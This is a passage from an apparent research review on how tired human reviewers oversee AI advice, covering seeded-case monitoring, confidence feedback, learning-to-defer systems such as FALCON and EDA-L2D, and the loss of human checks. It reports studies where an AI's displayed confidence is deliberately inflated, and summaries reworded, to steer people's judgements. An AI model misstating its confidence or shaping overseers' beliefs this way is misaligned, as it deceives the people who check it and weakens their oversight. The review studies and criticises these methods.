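Pooling helps because chance errors tend to cancel out, while a pattern that recurs every day remains. The moderator with 20 seeded cases in each half would reach 250 per half after 13 shifts. If earlier records had established that they start the day at 85%, about 115 late-shift cases would be enough. But the pooled result describes a typical shift and could easily miss a decline that happens only after a bad night's sleep. Pooling 13 moderators would give a result for the group in one day, but it would not identify who had declined. The average could be the same whether a few people got much worse or everyone got slightly worse. The same records of who was right on which cases could also help a system decide who should handle a case.

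Outcomes that become known later need even more pooling. The last row of the table uses the Norwegian screening figures from the tenth and 200th cases in a batch. With fewer than five known cancers per 1,000 readings, finding 1,250 cancers would take more than 250,000 readings at each position. The Norwegian researchers could estimate the decline because they had millions of readings and fitted a trend across all positions. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* warns that, because disease is rare, results for a doctor who reads few scans may be too imprecise to judge that doctor's performance.

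Later outcomes are easy to collect if someone already records them, but they arrive long after the shift has ended. They may also be one-sided. A moderator may learn about a wrongly removed post when its author appeals, but never hear about a harmful post they left up.

### What a false alarm does

Suppose a system tests every shift with 20 seeded cases in each half, and accuracy falls from 85% to 75% in one shift out of ten. In 1,000 shifts, the system would detect about 12 of the 100 real declines and report false declines in about 22 of the 900 steady shifts, because a test with a 5% error rate wrongly signals a decline 2.5% of the time and a rise equally often. Almost two-thirds of the reported declines would be false. With 250 seeded cases in each half, the system would detect 80 real declines and still report about 22 false ones.

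If the reviewer responds to an alarm by deferring to the AI, a correct alarm adds five right answers per hundred late-shift cases and a false alarm removes five. The system with 20 seeded cases in each half would then do more harm than good.

A false alarm could also cause confidence drift, as false feedback did in the experiment by Van Marcke and colleagues. A reviewer who is told they are slipping may begin to doubt good judgements, and their later ratings would then seem to confirm the alarm. If low scores lead to compulsory retraining, as they do at airports, a competent reviewer would also be off the job for a time.

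### Other explanations for a change

Even when a change is real, it may have a harmless cause. The reviewer may have improved with practice, or the queue may have become easier. The reviewer may also have good reason to trust the AI more. If an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the early-shift reviewer's first answers would match it in 78 of every 100 cases instead of 71, even though the reviewer had not changed.

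The table shows the results to expect under each explanation, assuming that the seeded cases are equally difficult throughout the shift and that the reviewer answers and rates them before seeing the AI's advice.

| What happened | Final answers matching the AI's | Accuracy on seeded cases | Confidence on seeded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer improved with practice | More or fewer | Higher | Higher, or level if they did not notice |
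| The queue became easier | More | Same | Almost the same |
| The AI improved and the reviewer noticed | More | Same | Same |
| The reviewer began to approve by habit | More | Lower | Possibly the same |
| Confidence rose without good reason | Fewer | Same | Higher |

Agreement rises in three of the five rows, and only one of those is a problem. The system can identify that row from accuracy on seeded cases, but it cannot use accuracy to distinguish an unjustified rise in confidence from an easier queue. To do that, it needs to ask for confidence ratings on the seeded cases, and on some ordinary cases too so that the request doesn't reveal which cases are seeded.

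The seeded cases need to be equally difficult early and late in the shift. In the coding experiment, people fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones throughout the shift. If 60% of the seeded cases are easy early on but only 40% are easy later, the reviewer's score will fall from 83% to 77% even though their ability hasn't changed.

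## Does correcting the overseer's confidence improve decisions?

Correcting an overseer's confidence has improved decisions in experiments, but apparently not for the intended reason. In the main study, people who got feedback on their confidence made more accurate final decisions but were no better at settling disagreements with the AI. Overstating an AI's confidence also raised accuracy, but in tasks where the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. By the end of a shift, some reviewers may have become less accurate than the AI while others have not, so the same message can help one reviewer and harm another.

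### Feedback, bets and second thoughts

Ma and colleagues tested three ways of improving calibration on 241 people, who judged strangers' incomes without an AI. Before rating their confidence, one group had to "think the opposite" by naming the facts that pointed to the other answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong. Another group could bet up to ten coins on each answer, with 200 coins worth a dollar. A third group first got feedback on 20 extra cases. After each case they saw the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy. A control group got no help.

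Thinking the opposite, betting and feedback all made people more accurate than the control group. Thinking the opposite and feedback also improved calibration, but betting had no significant effect. People found thinking the opposite more demanding than the other methods, which counts against using it on someone who is already tired. The control group had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and think-the-opposite groups rated theirs. Overseers may therefore not see a need for correction before they have received it.

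Ma and colleagues then tried the feedback method on people advised by an AI. They gave 57 people the feedback session, while 60 others went without. Everyone then answered each case, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 75% of the time.

The feedback group was better calibrated than the other group. When its members disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final answers were more accurate, and they under-relied on the AI less.

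But over-reliance did not change significantly, so better calibration did not visibly help people resist wrong advice. The feedback group also did not do significantly better on the cases where their first answer differed from the AI's. Those cases are the fairest test of the idea, because comparing your confidence with the AI's can only change the outcome when you disagree.

Much of the gain seems to have come from better first answers. The feedback group was right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, already more accurate than the AI, and the advice did not significantly improve on that. Better first answers also lower under-reliance as Ma and colleagues measure it, because a person who already agrees with correct advice has no reason to reject it.

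The feedback session showed people the right answers to extra cases, so it taught them about the task as well as about their confidence. The other group had only demonstration cases, so practice could explain the feedback group's better first answers. Practice is probably not the whole explanation, because betting and thinking the opposite raised accuracy in the earlier study without revealing any answers. Those methods may simply have made people more careful.

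Calibration also made some decisions worse. The feedback group made fewer errors than the other group when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but more errors when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Even a well-calibrated AI produces many cases of the second kind, where its confidence is misleading. In the 20 cases that Ma and colleagues chose for their first study, the AI was right on nine of the ten where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low. Its confidence was therefore misleading in seven cases, one of them a high-confidence error and six of them low-confidence correct answers.

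Cau and Spano used a similar feedback session before their own income task and found less benefit. Participants who then worked without an AI were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than they had been during the session. Everyone received the feedback, so the study cannot show how they would have done without it. Still, the result suggests that telling people they tend to be overconfident is not enough to change how they judge the next case.

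### What the "nearly 50%" gain assumes

A more ambitious idea is to set a person's confidence at whatever level would lead them to use the advice well, even if that level does not match their accuracy. Takayanagi and colleagues call this self-confidence shaping and report that it could improve the joint performance of a person and an AI by nearly 50%. That figure is an upper bound and is not a gain in accuracy.

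In the share-price experiment, the researchers did not try to change anyone's confidence. Unsure participants accepted more advice than confident ones, both correct and incorrect. They accepted correct advice 41.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for confident participants, a relative difference of nearly 50%.

Treating these differences as a possible gain assumes that a system could set anyone's confidence exactly, and that people it made unsure would behave like people who were already unsure. To lower people's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong, the system would also need to know which advice was wrong, in which case it could just correct the advice.

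A rough calculation suggests that most of the benefit of shaping people's confidence comes from knowing when the AI is wrong. Suppose people disagree with the AI on 100 yes/no questions, the AI is right on half of them, and people feel confident in half of their decisions. At the observed acceptance rates, about 51 of their final answers would be right. Perfect shaping would raise this to about 60. A system that could not tell good advice from bad might make everyone confident, which would give 53 or 54 right answers, or make everyone unsure, which would give 49.

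It is also hard to know when to step in. Takayanagi and colleagues' models distinguished high confidence from low with 67% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But they predict only how sure a person feels, and shaping confidence also requires knowing how sure that person should feel.

The researchers suggest changing an expert's confidence by rewording the case itself. Participants were more confident in their predictions after reading summaries with a positive or negative tone than after reading neutral ones containing the same facts, although the link between strength of tone and confidence was weak (a correlation of 0.22). In the researchers' example, a system detects that market turmoil has shaken an expert's confidence and rewrites company summaries to restore it. But participants used a single slider to report both their prediction and their confidence, so a more positive summary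 might change the direction of the expert's prediction as well as their confidence in it.

### Training people to judge their own answers

Raising or lowering a reviewer's overall confidence doesn't make them feel surer when right than when wrong, so some researchers have tried to train that ability directly.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter. The training took eight sessions of 270 trials, with a test before and after. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone stayed right about 75% of the time. After every 27 trials, 32 people earned points for coping with harder images, and the other 29 earned points for well-judged confidence, using the rule

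score = 1 − (a − p)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the probability of being right that the person's rating implies.

The people who earned points for their confidence became better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to a memory task they had not trained on. Their overall confidence jumped in the first training session and then stayed level. The difference in confidence between their right and wrong answers grew more gradually, with the largest increase coming later. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the early jump made the later improvement possible.

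Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, offer a less encouraging explanation. Participants rated their confidence from 1 ("very low") to 4 ("very high"). On a question with two options, very low confidence naturally means a guess, which has a 50% chance of being right. But the scoring rule treated a 1 as a 0% chance, a 2 as 33%, a 3 as 67% and a 4 as 100%. Under this rule, someone who is right 75% of the time scores 0.64 on average if they always answer 2, and 0.81 if they always answer 3. Switching from 2 to 3 would make them appear better calibrated even if they had learnt nothing about which of their answers are right. The first test also offered no points, so introducing them later might have raised people's confidence too.

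Carpenter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. In their simulations, a general rise in confidence improved the calibration score but did not make people look better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rouy and colleagues therefore checked when that separation had improved, and found that most of the change came abruptly, between the first test and the first training session. The trained group gained no more than the control group from the first training session to the last.

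They then repeated the training with 18 new people, offering rewards in every session and using a scale from 50% to 100%. Compared with the original control group, the new participants showed no improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. The sample was small, though. Participants also learnt how the scoring worked before the first session, so the study would have missed any quick benefit from that explanation.

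Haddara and Rahnev (2022) found a similar result in a much larger study, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*. They gave about half of 518 people feedback after every trial. The feedback reduced bias, but it did not make people better at the task or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. By contrast, Zhai, Yang and colleagues combined 46 articles in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities* and found an average benefit of a little over half a standard deviation. But they pooled questionnaires with behavioural tests, and the programmes ranged from school lessons to meditation, so the average is weak evidence of what would help a radiologist or a moderator.

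Feedback therefore seems better at raising or lowering people's confidence overall than at helping them tell which of their decisions are more likely to be right. It would help a reviewer whose confidence had fallen by ten points on every case for no good reason more than one who had lost track of which cases they find hard.

### Making the AI sound surer than it is

A designer can change how sure the AI appears instead of how sure people feel. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, did this in four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities from photos, spotting sarcasm and judging incomes. People answered on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They left it unchanged in about half of the cases.

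The researchers trained a model on this behaviour to predict whether someone would respond to advice and how far they would move. They then used it to find the distortion of the AI's confidence that would most improve people's final answers. If *c* is the AI's real confidence in its answer, the displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−(αL + β))), where L = ln(c / (1 − c))

α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the real one, and β sets a minimum. With both equal to 1, for example, the AI would display 80% when its real confidence was 60%, and 92% when it was 80%. Its answers stay the same, and the display still shows higher confidence for advice the AI is more confident in.

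Vodrahalli and colleagues randomly gave people either the original or the distorted confidence, with 50 people in each task. The distorted version raised final accuracy in nearly every task. When they repeated two of the tasks in Britain, the distorted version raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

One objection is that the display becomes misleading. An overseer needs to know how often the AI will be wrong, and can't work that out from a distorted "92%". But people made poor use of the accurate numbers and made better decisions with the distorted ones. Vodrahalli and colleagues compare the distortion to a nudge, though they accept that it can mislead users and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use.

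The reply also depends on the AI being more accurate than the person. An exaggerated display makes people switch to the AI's answer more often, which helps only if the AI is usually right when the two disagree. The table gives estimates of how often the AI would be right in those cases if its errors and the person's were independent.

| Task | Person alone | AI | AI right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
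| Paintings | 64% | 90% | 84% |
| Cities | 71% | 87% | 74% |
| Incomes | 70% | 78% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 78% | 57% |
| Reviewer, late in the shift | 75% | 80% | 57% |
| Reviewer, early in the shift | 85% | 80% | 41% |

The distortion worked best for paintings and cities, where the AI had the largest advantage. The late-shift reviewer resembles the people in the sarcasm task, where there was much less to gain. Early in the shift, each extra switch to the AI's answer would be more likely to replace a right answer than a wrong one. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they assumed that people would respond to the AI in the same way throughout. A reviewer might instead learn to discount the inflated numbers, or become more confident, as people in the income experiment did when they worked with a more confident AI.

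In another experiment, misstating the AI's confidence made its advice less useful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people name the city in a photo with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points when the AI was well calibrated, 7.2 when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI noticed the problem.

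In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people how well calibrated their AI was and showed them how often it was right. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. People with an overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, so their final accuracy was not significantly better. An employer that exaggerates an AI's confidence therefore risks losing reviewers' trust in good advice as well as bad if they find out.

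### Four messages late in a shift

Late in a shift, an assistant could give the same advice as before, add the reviewer's recent record, warn that tired people make more mistakes, or word its advice more forcefully. The right choice depends on whether the reviewer's accuracy has fallen, which the assistant usually doesn't know.

In a hypothetical example, two reviewers both feel 85% sure of every answer. One's accuracy has fallen to 75%, while the other is still right 85% of the time. The AI is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence, and each reviewer sides with whoever seems surer, themselves or the AI. The fatigue warning lowers a reviewer's confidence by ten points, and forceful wording makes the AI seem 90% sure. In the last column, reviewer accuracy falls in one shift out of ten.

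| Message | Final accuracy, reviewer who has slipped | Final accuracy, reviewer who has not | Average over all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice as before | 75% | 85% | 84% |
| Same advice plus an exact record | 80% | 85% | 84.5% |
| Same advice plus a record based on 20 seeded cases | 78% | 84% | 83.5% |
| General warning about fatigue | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| More forceful advice | 80% | 80% | 80% |

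The warning and the forceful wording make both reviewers defer to the AI, which would improve decisions overall only if accuracy fell in more than half of all shifts. The screening and telephone-nurse studies give no reason to expect that.

An exact record helps the first reviewer and has no effect on the second. Of the four messages, only this one could also help a reviewer whose confidence has fallen to 75% while their accuracy is still 85%, because it would show them that they are more accurate than they think.

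Real records are less reliable. Suppose each reviewer defers whenever they got fewer than 16 of their last 20 seeded cases right. The first reviewer would then correctly defer 59% of the time, and the second would wrongly defer 17% of the time. As with false alarms about drift, the wrong deferrals would do slightly more harm than the correct ones do good. With about 100 recent seeded cases, which would usually mean combining several shifts, using the record would do slightly more good than harm.

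A record would be more useful if it scored each kind of case separately. The late-shift reviewer could then see where to keep their own answer and where to defer, which an overall score of 75% cannot show. But each score would need its own seeded cases.

These figures assume that people always follow the more confident party, so the real effects of all four messages would probably be smaller. In the share-price experiment, even unsure participants kept their own answer in most disagreements. They also paid less attention than confident participants to how accurate the AI was. Takayanagi and colleagues told participants, at random, that the AI was right either 51% or 80% of the time. When they disagreed with the AI, confident participants accepted 16% of the weaker AI's advice and 30% of the stronger AI's. Unsure participants accepted 40% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.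 A warning that makes reviewers doubt themselves might also make them less careful about which advice they accept.

A fatigue warning could work better if it made people recheck their answers instead of doubting them. Thinking the opposite seems to have had that effect in Ma and colleagues' second study, and it could help both reviewers. But a prompt to think independently is not always enough, since physicians in the heart-sound experiment did no better when they had to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Forceful wording has the weakest case of the four, and it also raises the question of whether it is an acceptable way to treat the person checking the AI.

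None of these experiments timed a message to a change in someone's confidence or accuracy within a session. Ma and colleagues gave feedback before the task began, Carpenter and colleagues gave it after every 27 trials, and Vodrahalli and colleagues distorted the AI's confidence throughout. To detect a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, a trial of the four messages would need about 1,100 late-shift cases with known answers for each message. It would also have to include reviewers who had not slipped, because they are the ones a badly timed message would harm.

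## Should the system change who decides as the overseer tires?

In simulations, handing decisions from a tiring person to a model has raised accuracy by roughly one to five percentage points. But nobody has tested such a system on professionals at work. The system has to estimate how accurate the person is at that moment, and it removes the human check from every case it takes over, including the ones the model gets wrong. The approach makes most sense where fatigue is severe and predictable, and where something other than the tired person would reveal the model's mistakes.

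### How learning to defer works

Learning to defer means training a system to decide, case by case, whether a model or a person should answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the idea in *Predict Responsibly* as an improvement on "rejection learning", in which a model hands over any case where it has low confidence, regardless of how good the next decision-maker is. If a model has low confidence about an unpigmented melanoma but the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should still answer.

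The model either decides a case itself or passes it to the overseer. If it instead advised the overseer on every case, the overseer would still make every decision.

The system has two parts. A classifier chooses an answer, and a "rejector" decides whether to use that answer or send the case to the human. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule that minimises errors. For a case *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the human's chance of being right, and let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the model's most likely answer is right. The system should defer to the human if

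h(x) ≥ m(x)

The system compares the two chances of error, 1 − h(x) and 1 − m(x), and assigns the decision to whoever has the smaller one. If the human's time has a cost, the system first subtracts that cost from h(x).

The system has to estimate both chances from past cases for which it has the right answer and the human's answer. Mozannar and Sontag's method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the system for favouring the right answer, and also for favouring "defer" if the human got that case right. Because the classifier and the choice to defer are trained together, the classifier can concentrate on the cases the human finds difficult, which matters when the model is too simple to do well on every case.

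### When the human's accuracy changes

The original rule assumes that the human is equally good all day. Mou and colleagues replace *h*(*x*) with *h*(*x*, *t*), the human's chance of being right about case *x* at time *t*. The system now defers if

h(x, t) ≥ m(x)

The model's side of the comparison has no *t* because the model doesn't tire.

In the reviewer example, suppose the AI is 80% sure of "yes" on a case and gives "no" the other 20%. An ideally trained system divides its preference between "yes", "no" and "defer" in proportion to 0.80, 0.20 and the reviewer's chance of being right. Early in the shift, the shares are 43% for "yes", 11% for "no" and 46% for "defer", so the case goes to the reviewer. Late in the shift, they are 46%, 11% and 43%, so the AI decides.

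If the system has no other information about the cases, it sends all of them to the reviewer in the first half of the shift and none in the second. Final accuracy is then 85% in the first half and 80% in the second, or 82.5% overall. A system that ignored the time would have only the reviewer's average accuracy, which is 80%, the same as the AI's, so it could do no better than 80%.

Knowing which cases the reviewer finds hard can be more useful than knowing how far into the shift they are. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The reviewer is right on 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones early in the shift, and on 90% and 60% late, while the AI is right on 80% of both throughout. The best rule is then to send the easy cases to the reviewer and the hard ones to the AI all day. Accuracy is 87.5% early and 85% late, and tracking the reviewer's decline would not improve it. Mou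 and colleagues make the general point that tracking the human's accuracy helps only if the better decision-maker for a given case changes during the session.

### FALCON: planning around fatigue

If deciding cases tires people, each case sent to the human makes later ones harder. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) built a system called FALCON to plan for this.

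Suppose a reviewer is right on 95% of the first ten cases they decide and 75% after that. The AI is right on 94% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and ten easy cases arrive before ten hard ones. A system that considers only the current case gives all twenty to the reviewer, who gets 17 right on average. A system that plans ahead gives the easy cases to the AI and the hard ones to the reviewer, and together they get 18.9 right on average.

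FALCON represents the human by a curve with two phases, in which accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls with fatigue. If ρ is the number of cases the person has decided so far, their accuracy is

w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(ρ/ρ_peak)²

until they reach their peak at ρ_peak, and then

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Here w₀ is their accuracy at the start, w_peak the highest it reaches and w_base the lowest it falls to. The decline is half complete at ρ_mid, and *k* sets how steep it is. In one of the researchers' examples, for a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after ten decisions, then falls to about 98% after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. This decline is far steeper than any in the breast-screening records.

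The system chooses who decides each case based on the case itself and on ρ, the person's workload so far. Only cases the person decides add to the workload. The person doesn't recover during cases the AI decides, but the workload resets to zero at the start of the next session.

FALCON also has a workload budget, which sets a minimum and maximum number of cases for the human. For example, to make the AI decide about 40% of the cases (a coverage of 0.4), the researchers required the human to decide between 55% and 65%. FALCON learns by trial and error on simulated sessions. It receives a point for each correct final answer and a penalty that grows the longer it stays outside the budget.

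Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. The table gives accuracy averaged over every level of coverage, from all-human to all-AI.

| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| Colon tissue | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Photos sorted by emotion | 63.3% | 64.4% |
| Mouse bone | 84.6% | 86.1% |

FALCON's advantage depended on how fast the simulated human tired. When the researchers trained and tested each method on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.8 points if the human stayed accurate, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. When the human barely tired, no method of sharing the work did better than leaving all of it to one party. An experienced mammogram reader, whose ability hardly changes over 200 cases, might therefore gain little from such a system.

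### EDA-L2D: learning from past answers

FALCON counts cases but doesn't check whether the person's answers are right. Mou and colleagues built a system that can use this feedback, called EDA-L2D (Expert-Drift-Adapted Learning to Defer). It contains a recurrent neural network, a kind of model that carries a memory from one step of a sequence to the next. At each step, the network receives the new case and the most recent feedback on whether the human was right, and estimates whether to defer to the human. The researchers also built a simpler version that uses no feedback and has a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence.

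To find realistic patterns of drift, they examined labels from 2,571 people who had each classified 200 small photos of animals and vehicles for a dataset called CIFAR-10H. The annotators were 94.9% accurate on average. For 18 of them, accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other people stayed accurate on the same photos, so harder photos don't explain the falls.

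The researchers chose three of the 18 annotators, compressed their accuracy curves into 50 steps, and trained the system with simulated experts who followed those curves. The table compares EDA-L2D with a standard system that ignores time. The last column shows EDA-L2D's gain when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers instead of simulating them.

| Annotator's accuracy | Standard system | EDA-L2D | EDA-L2D without feedback | Gain on real answers |
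|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect for 120 photos, then collapses | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% | 3.8 points |
| Drops to about 15% for a while, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% | 1.8 points |
| Improves, later declines, then partly recovers | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The simulated gains were 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points, close to those on real answers. Each person gave only 200 real answers, so the last gain on real answers, 0.8 points, could be due to chance.

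Withholding feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 points because the system had already learnt when each annotator would get worse. If someone's accuracy always collapses after the 30th step, the step number is enough to predict it, and learning that they got the 29th photo right adds little. Feedback helped somewhat more when an annotator did something unexpected, improving performance by 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three annotators during an unforeseen 15-point drop in accuracy.

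This also limits what the replay of real answers can show. The 200 replayed answers had also produced the accuracy curve used in training, so the system had been trained on the timing of that person's lapses. That information would not be available in advance for a moderator at work. When the researchers extended the sequences beyond the 50 steps used in training, the recurrent network sometimes did worse than the standard system. For the third annotator, it lost 1.6 points if accuracy was ten points lower than at the end of training. The simpler version, which kept using its last rule, stayed ahead of the standard system for all three annotators.

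The simpler version of EDA-L2D raised the average AUROC over 14 chest X-ray findings from 0.792 to 0.837, and the recurrent version raised it to 0.836. AUROC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a second drift pattern, from emergency department trainees, AUROC rose from 0.774 to about 0.807.

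### Would real overseers tire like this?

The humans in nearly all of these tests were simulated. For the chest X-ray test, Mou and colleagues took the timing of the drift from the study of trainees' reports edited by senior radiologists, then rescaled the drift so that accuracy ran from 69.5% to 88.5%. That range came from radiologists' accuracy on different findings, not at different hours, so it probably overstated how much one person varies over a week. Even so, the drift was too small to change which cases the system should defer, so they amplified it until the simulated radiologist's accuracy swung between 50%, no better than a coin toss, and 100%.

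They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how radiologists perform. It shows that the system can follow a large drift, but the need to amplify the pattern suggests that a realistic drift might make no practical difference.

The three annotators are also unusual, since fewer than 1% of the people in the dataset declined as much as they did. The one who produced the largest gain had failed the attention checks and may have stopped trying rather than become tired.

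Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with a curve from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correctly recalling cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON outperformed the other methods, but they applied the curve to simulated answers about colon tissue. They also treated the fall in the recall rate for cancers as a loss of overall accuracy. In the Norwegian screening records, readers missed more cancers late in a batch mainly because they had become more reluctant to recall women. A system that measured only missed cancers would take work away from these readers as if they had become worse at reading.

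The simulated experts also made mistakes at random, so at any given moment they were as accurate on confusing pictures as on obvious ones. Real people often fail on the same cases as models, which leaves less to gain from choosing between them. Of the tests here, only the one that replayed the three annotators' answers includes this overlap.

### Recovery that the system cannot see

A system can learn how accurate a reviewer is only from cases that it sends to them and that someone later verifies. If it stops deferring because the reviewer seems tired, it stops receiving this evidence. The reviewer might return from lunch at 85% accuracy, but the system would still treat them as 75% accurate. If the system instead overestimates the reviewer, it keeps sending them cases and can correct its estimate from their verified errors.

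Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) does this by having the system sometimes choose at random among all its options, which include every possible answer and every available expert. With yes/no cases and one reviewer, there are three options, so sending the reviewer an extra 5% of cases this way would mean giving random answers to another 10%. A hospital could avoid the random answers by randomly choosing only which cases to send to the reviewer.

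Even then, the evidence would accumulate slowly. Detecting a recovery from 75% to 85% takes about 130 cases with known answers, by the same kind of calculation as for seeded cases. If the reviewer gets 5% of the queue, collecting those 130 takes a queue of 2,600 cases, more than most people see in a shift. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their system gradually approaches the best fixed policy. But the bound they prove on its average shortfall per case shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases, which makes the system more useful over months than over an afternoon.

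A workplace could use seeded cases to check on the reviewer without risking real decisions. It could also assume that a break helps and start sending the reviewer cases again afterwards, though neither FALCON nor EDA-L2D explicitly models the effects of breaks.

### Sending people different cases can change their accuracy

The rule for deferring assumes that the human is equally good at a case whatever else is in their queue. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that the rest of the queue does affect how well people judge a case. It first showed that deferral systems can produce lopsided queues. In one set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three standard methods deferred about 10% of images overall, they deferred 38% to 48% of the collapsed-lung images.

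They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images that a deferral system had passed on into "smooth" and "non-smooth". People whose queue was evenly split were right 75% of the time, while those whose queue was 90% one type were right only about 65% of the time. Accuracy fell on the common type but not on the rare one. For example, people recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies in a balanced queue but 62% when nearly all the galaxies were smooth.

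Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix of answers and began to doubt a long run of identical ones. In the lopsided queues, the longer someone had been giving the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This analysis was exploratory, and a radiologist who knows that most scans are normal may not share that expectation. Accuracy did not change over the session, so tiredness doesn't explain the result.

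The ten-point difference is as large as the reviewer's entire decline over the shift. A system that changed the mix of cases late in the day could lower the reviewer's accuracy, attribute the drop to fatigue, and take away even more cases.

### Accuracy without confidence

Neither FALCON nor EDA-L2D accounts for how sure the person feels. In one way this is an advantage. If the system sends a case without advice, a reviewer who has lost confidence for no good reason can't defer to the AI. And if a reviewer's accuracy has fallen but their confidence hasn't, the system can pass their cases to the AI without having to persuade them.

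Both benefits require the system to know the reviewer's accuracy, which is difficult to measure within a shift. The system also can't use the reviewer's sense of which cases they find hard, because it assigns each case before they have looked at it. Taking work away can also act as feedback. A reviewer who notices that the difficult cases have stopped coming may conclude that they are slipping, and in experiments, false feedback of that sort has lowered people's confidence. These tests could not detect this effect because they used simulated experts, which can't react in this way.

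### Losing the human check

The most serious objection is that the system removes a human check on the model just when it decides that the human has become unreliable. If the AI in the reviewer example decides every late-shift case, nobody can catch its errors.

Suppose the AI's accuracy drops from 80% to 60%, perhaps because a hospital has bought a new scanner or scammers have changed their wording. The AI would then be 15 points less accurate than the tired overseer, a loss three times as large as the gain from letting it decide on a normal day. Judged only on average accuracy, handing over the late shift would still be worthwhile unless the AI failed like this in more than a quarter of late shifts.

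Few AI systems should fail that often. But average accuracy leaves out the value of discovering a failure. If the tired reviewer were still answering every case during a failure, they would disagree with the AI on 45 cases in every hundred instead of the usual 35, and be right in two-thirds of those disagreements instead of 43%. The reviewer might not notice the failure, since the physicians in the heart-sound experiment mostly failed to report that their AI had stopped working. But someone monitoring the number of disagreements could notice, provided the reviewer was still answering.

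The deferral rule gives no protection here, because it relies on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. If the model is confident but wrong about an unfamiliar kind of case, the rule will not send that case to the human. FALCON's minimum workload guarantees that the human decides some cases, but those may not be the ones the model gets wrong.

Mou and colleagues acknowledge that handing more cases to the model can reduce oversight if the model errs, and respond that experts "should remain able to override it". They also warn that employers could use the records of people's mistakes to monitor them, and recommend restricting the records to deferral decisions.

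The right to override the model is worth little unless the reviewer sees the case, but checking every decision means doing the original job again while tired. The experiments did not test anything between checking every decision and checking none. They treated the model's answers as final, so the reported gains don't include the effect of overrides, which could be good or bad. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) also mentions the risk that it may be unclear who is responsible when a model and a person share decisions.

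The objection is strongest when the human's job is to approve an AI agent's actions. A case taken away from a tired radiologist still gets a diagnosis, but if requests are taken away from a tired engineer, the agent acts without approval unless a separate system checks its actions.

### Changing the information instead of the decision-maker

Some researchers would keep the person in charge of every decision and change the help they get. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, object that learning to defer leaves people without help on the cases it sends them, which are often the hardest. They propose "learning to guide", in which the machine offers written guidance instead of a ready-made answer. Their results on a medical diagnosis task were promising but preliminary.

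Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, have a system choose when to show the person extra information, such as an AI's prediction. For each case, it estimates the value of the information:

value = chance of human error without it − chance of human error with it

If showing information uses resources, the system shows it only in the cases where it has the highest positive value. The system withholds information with negative value even when showing it uses no resources.

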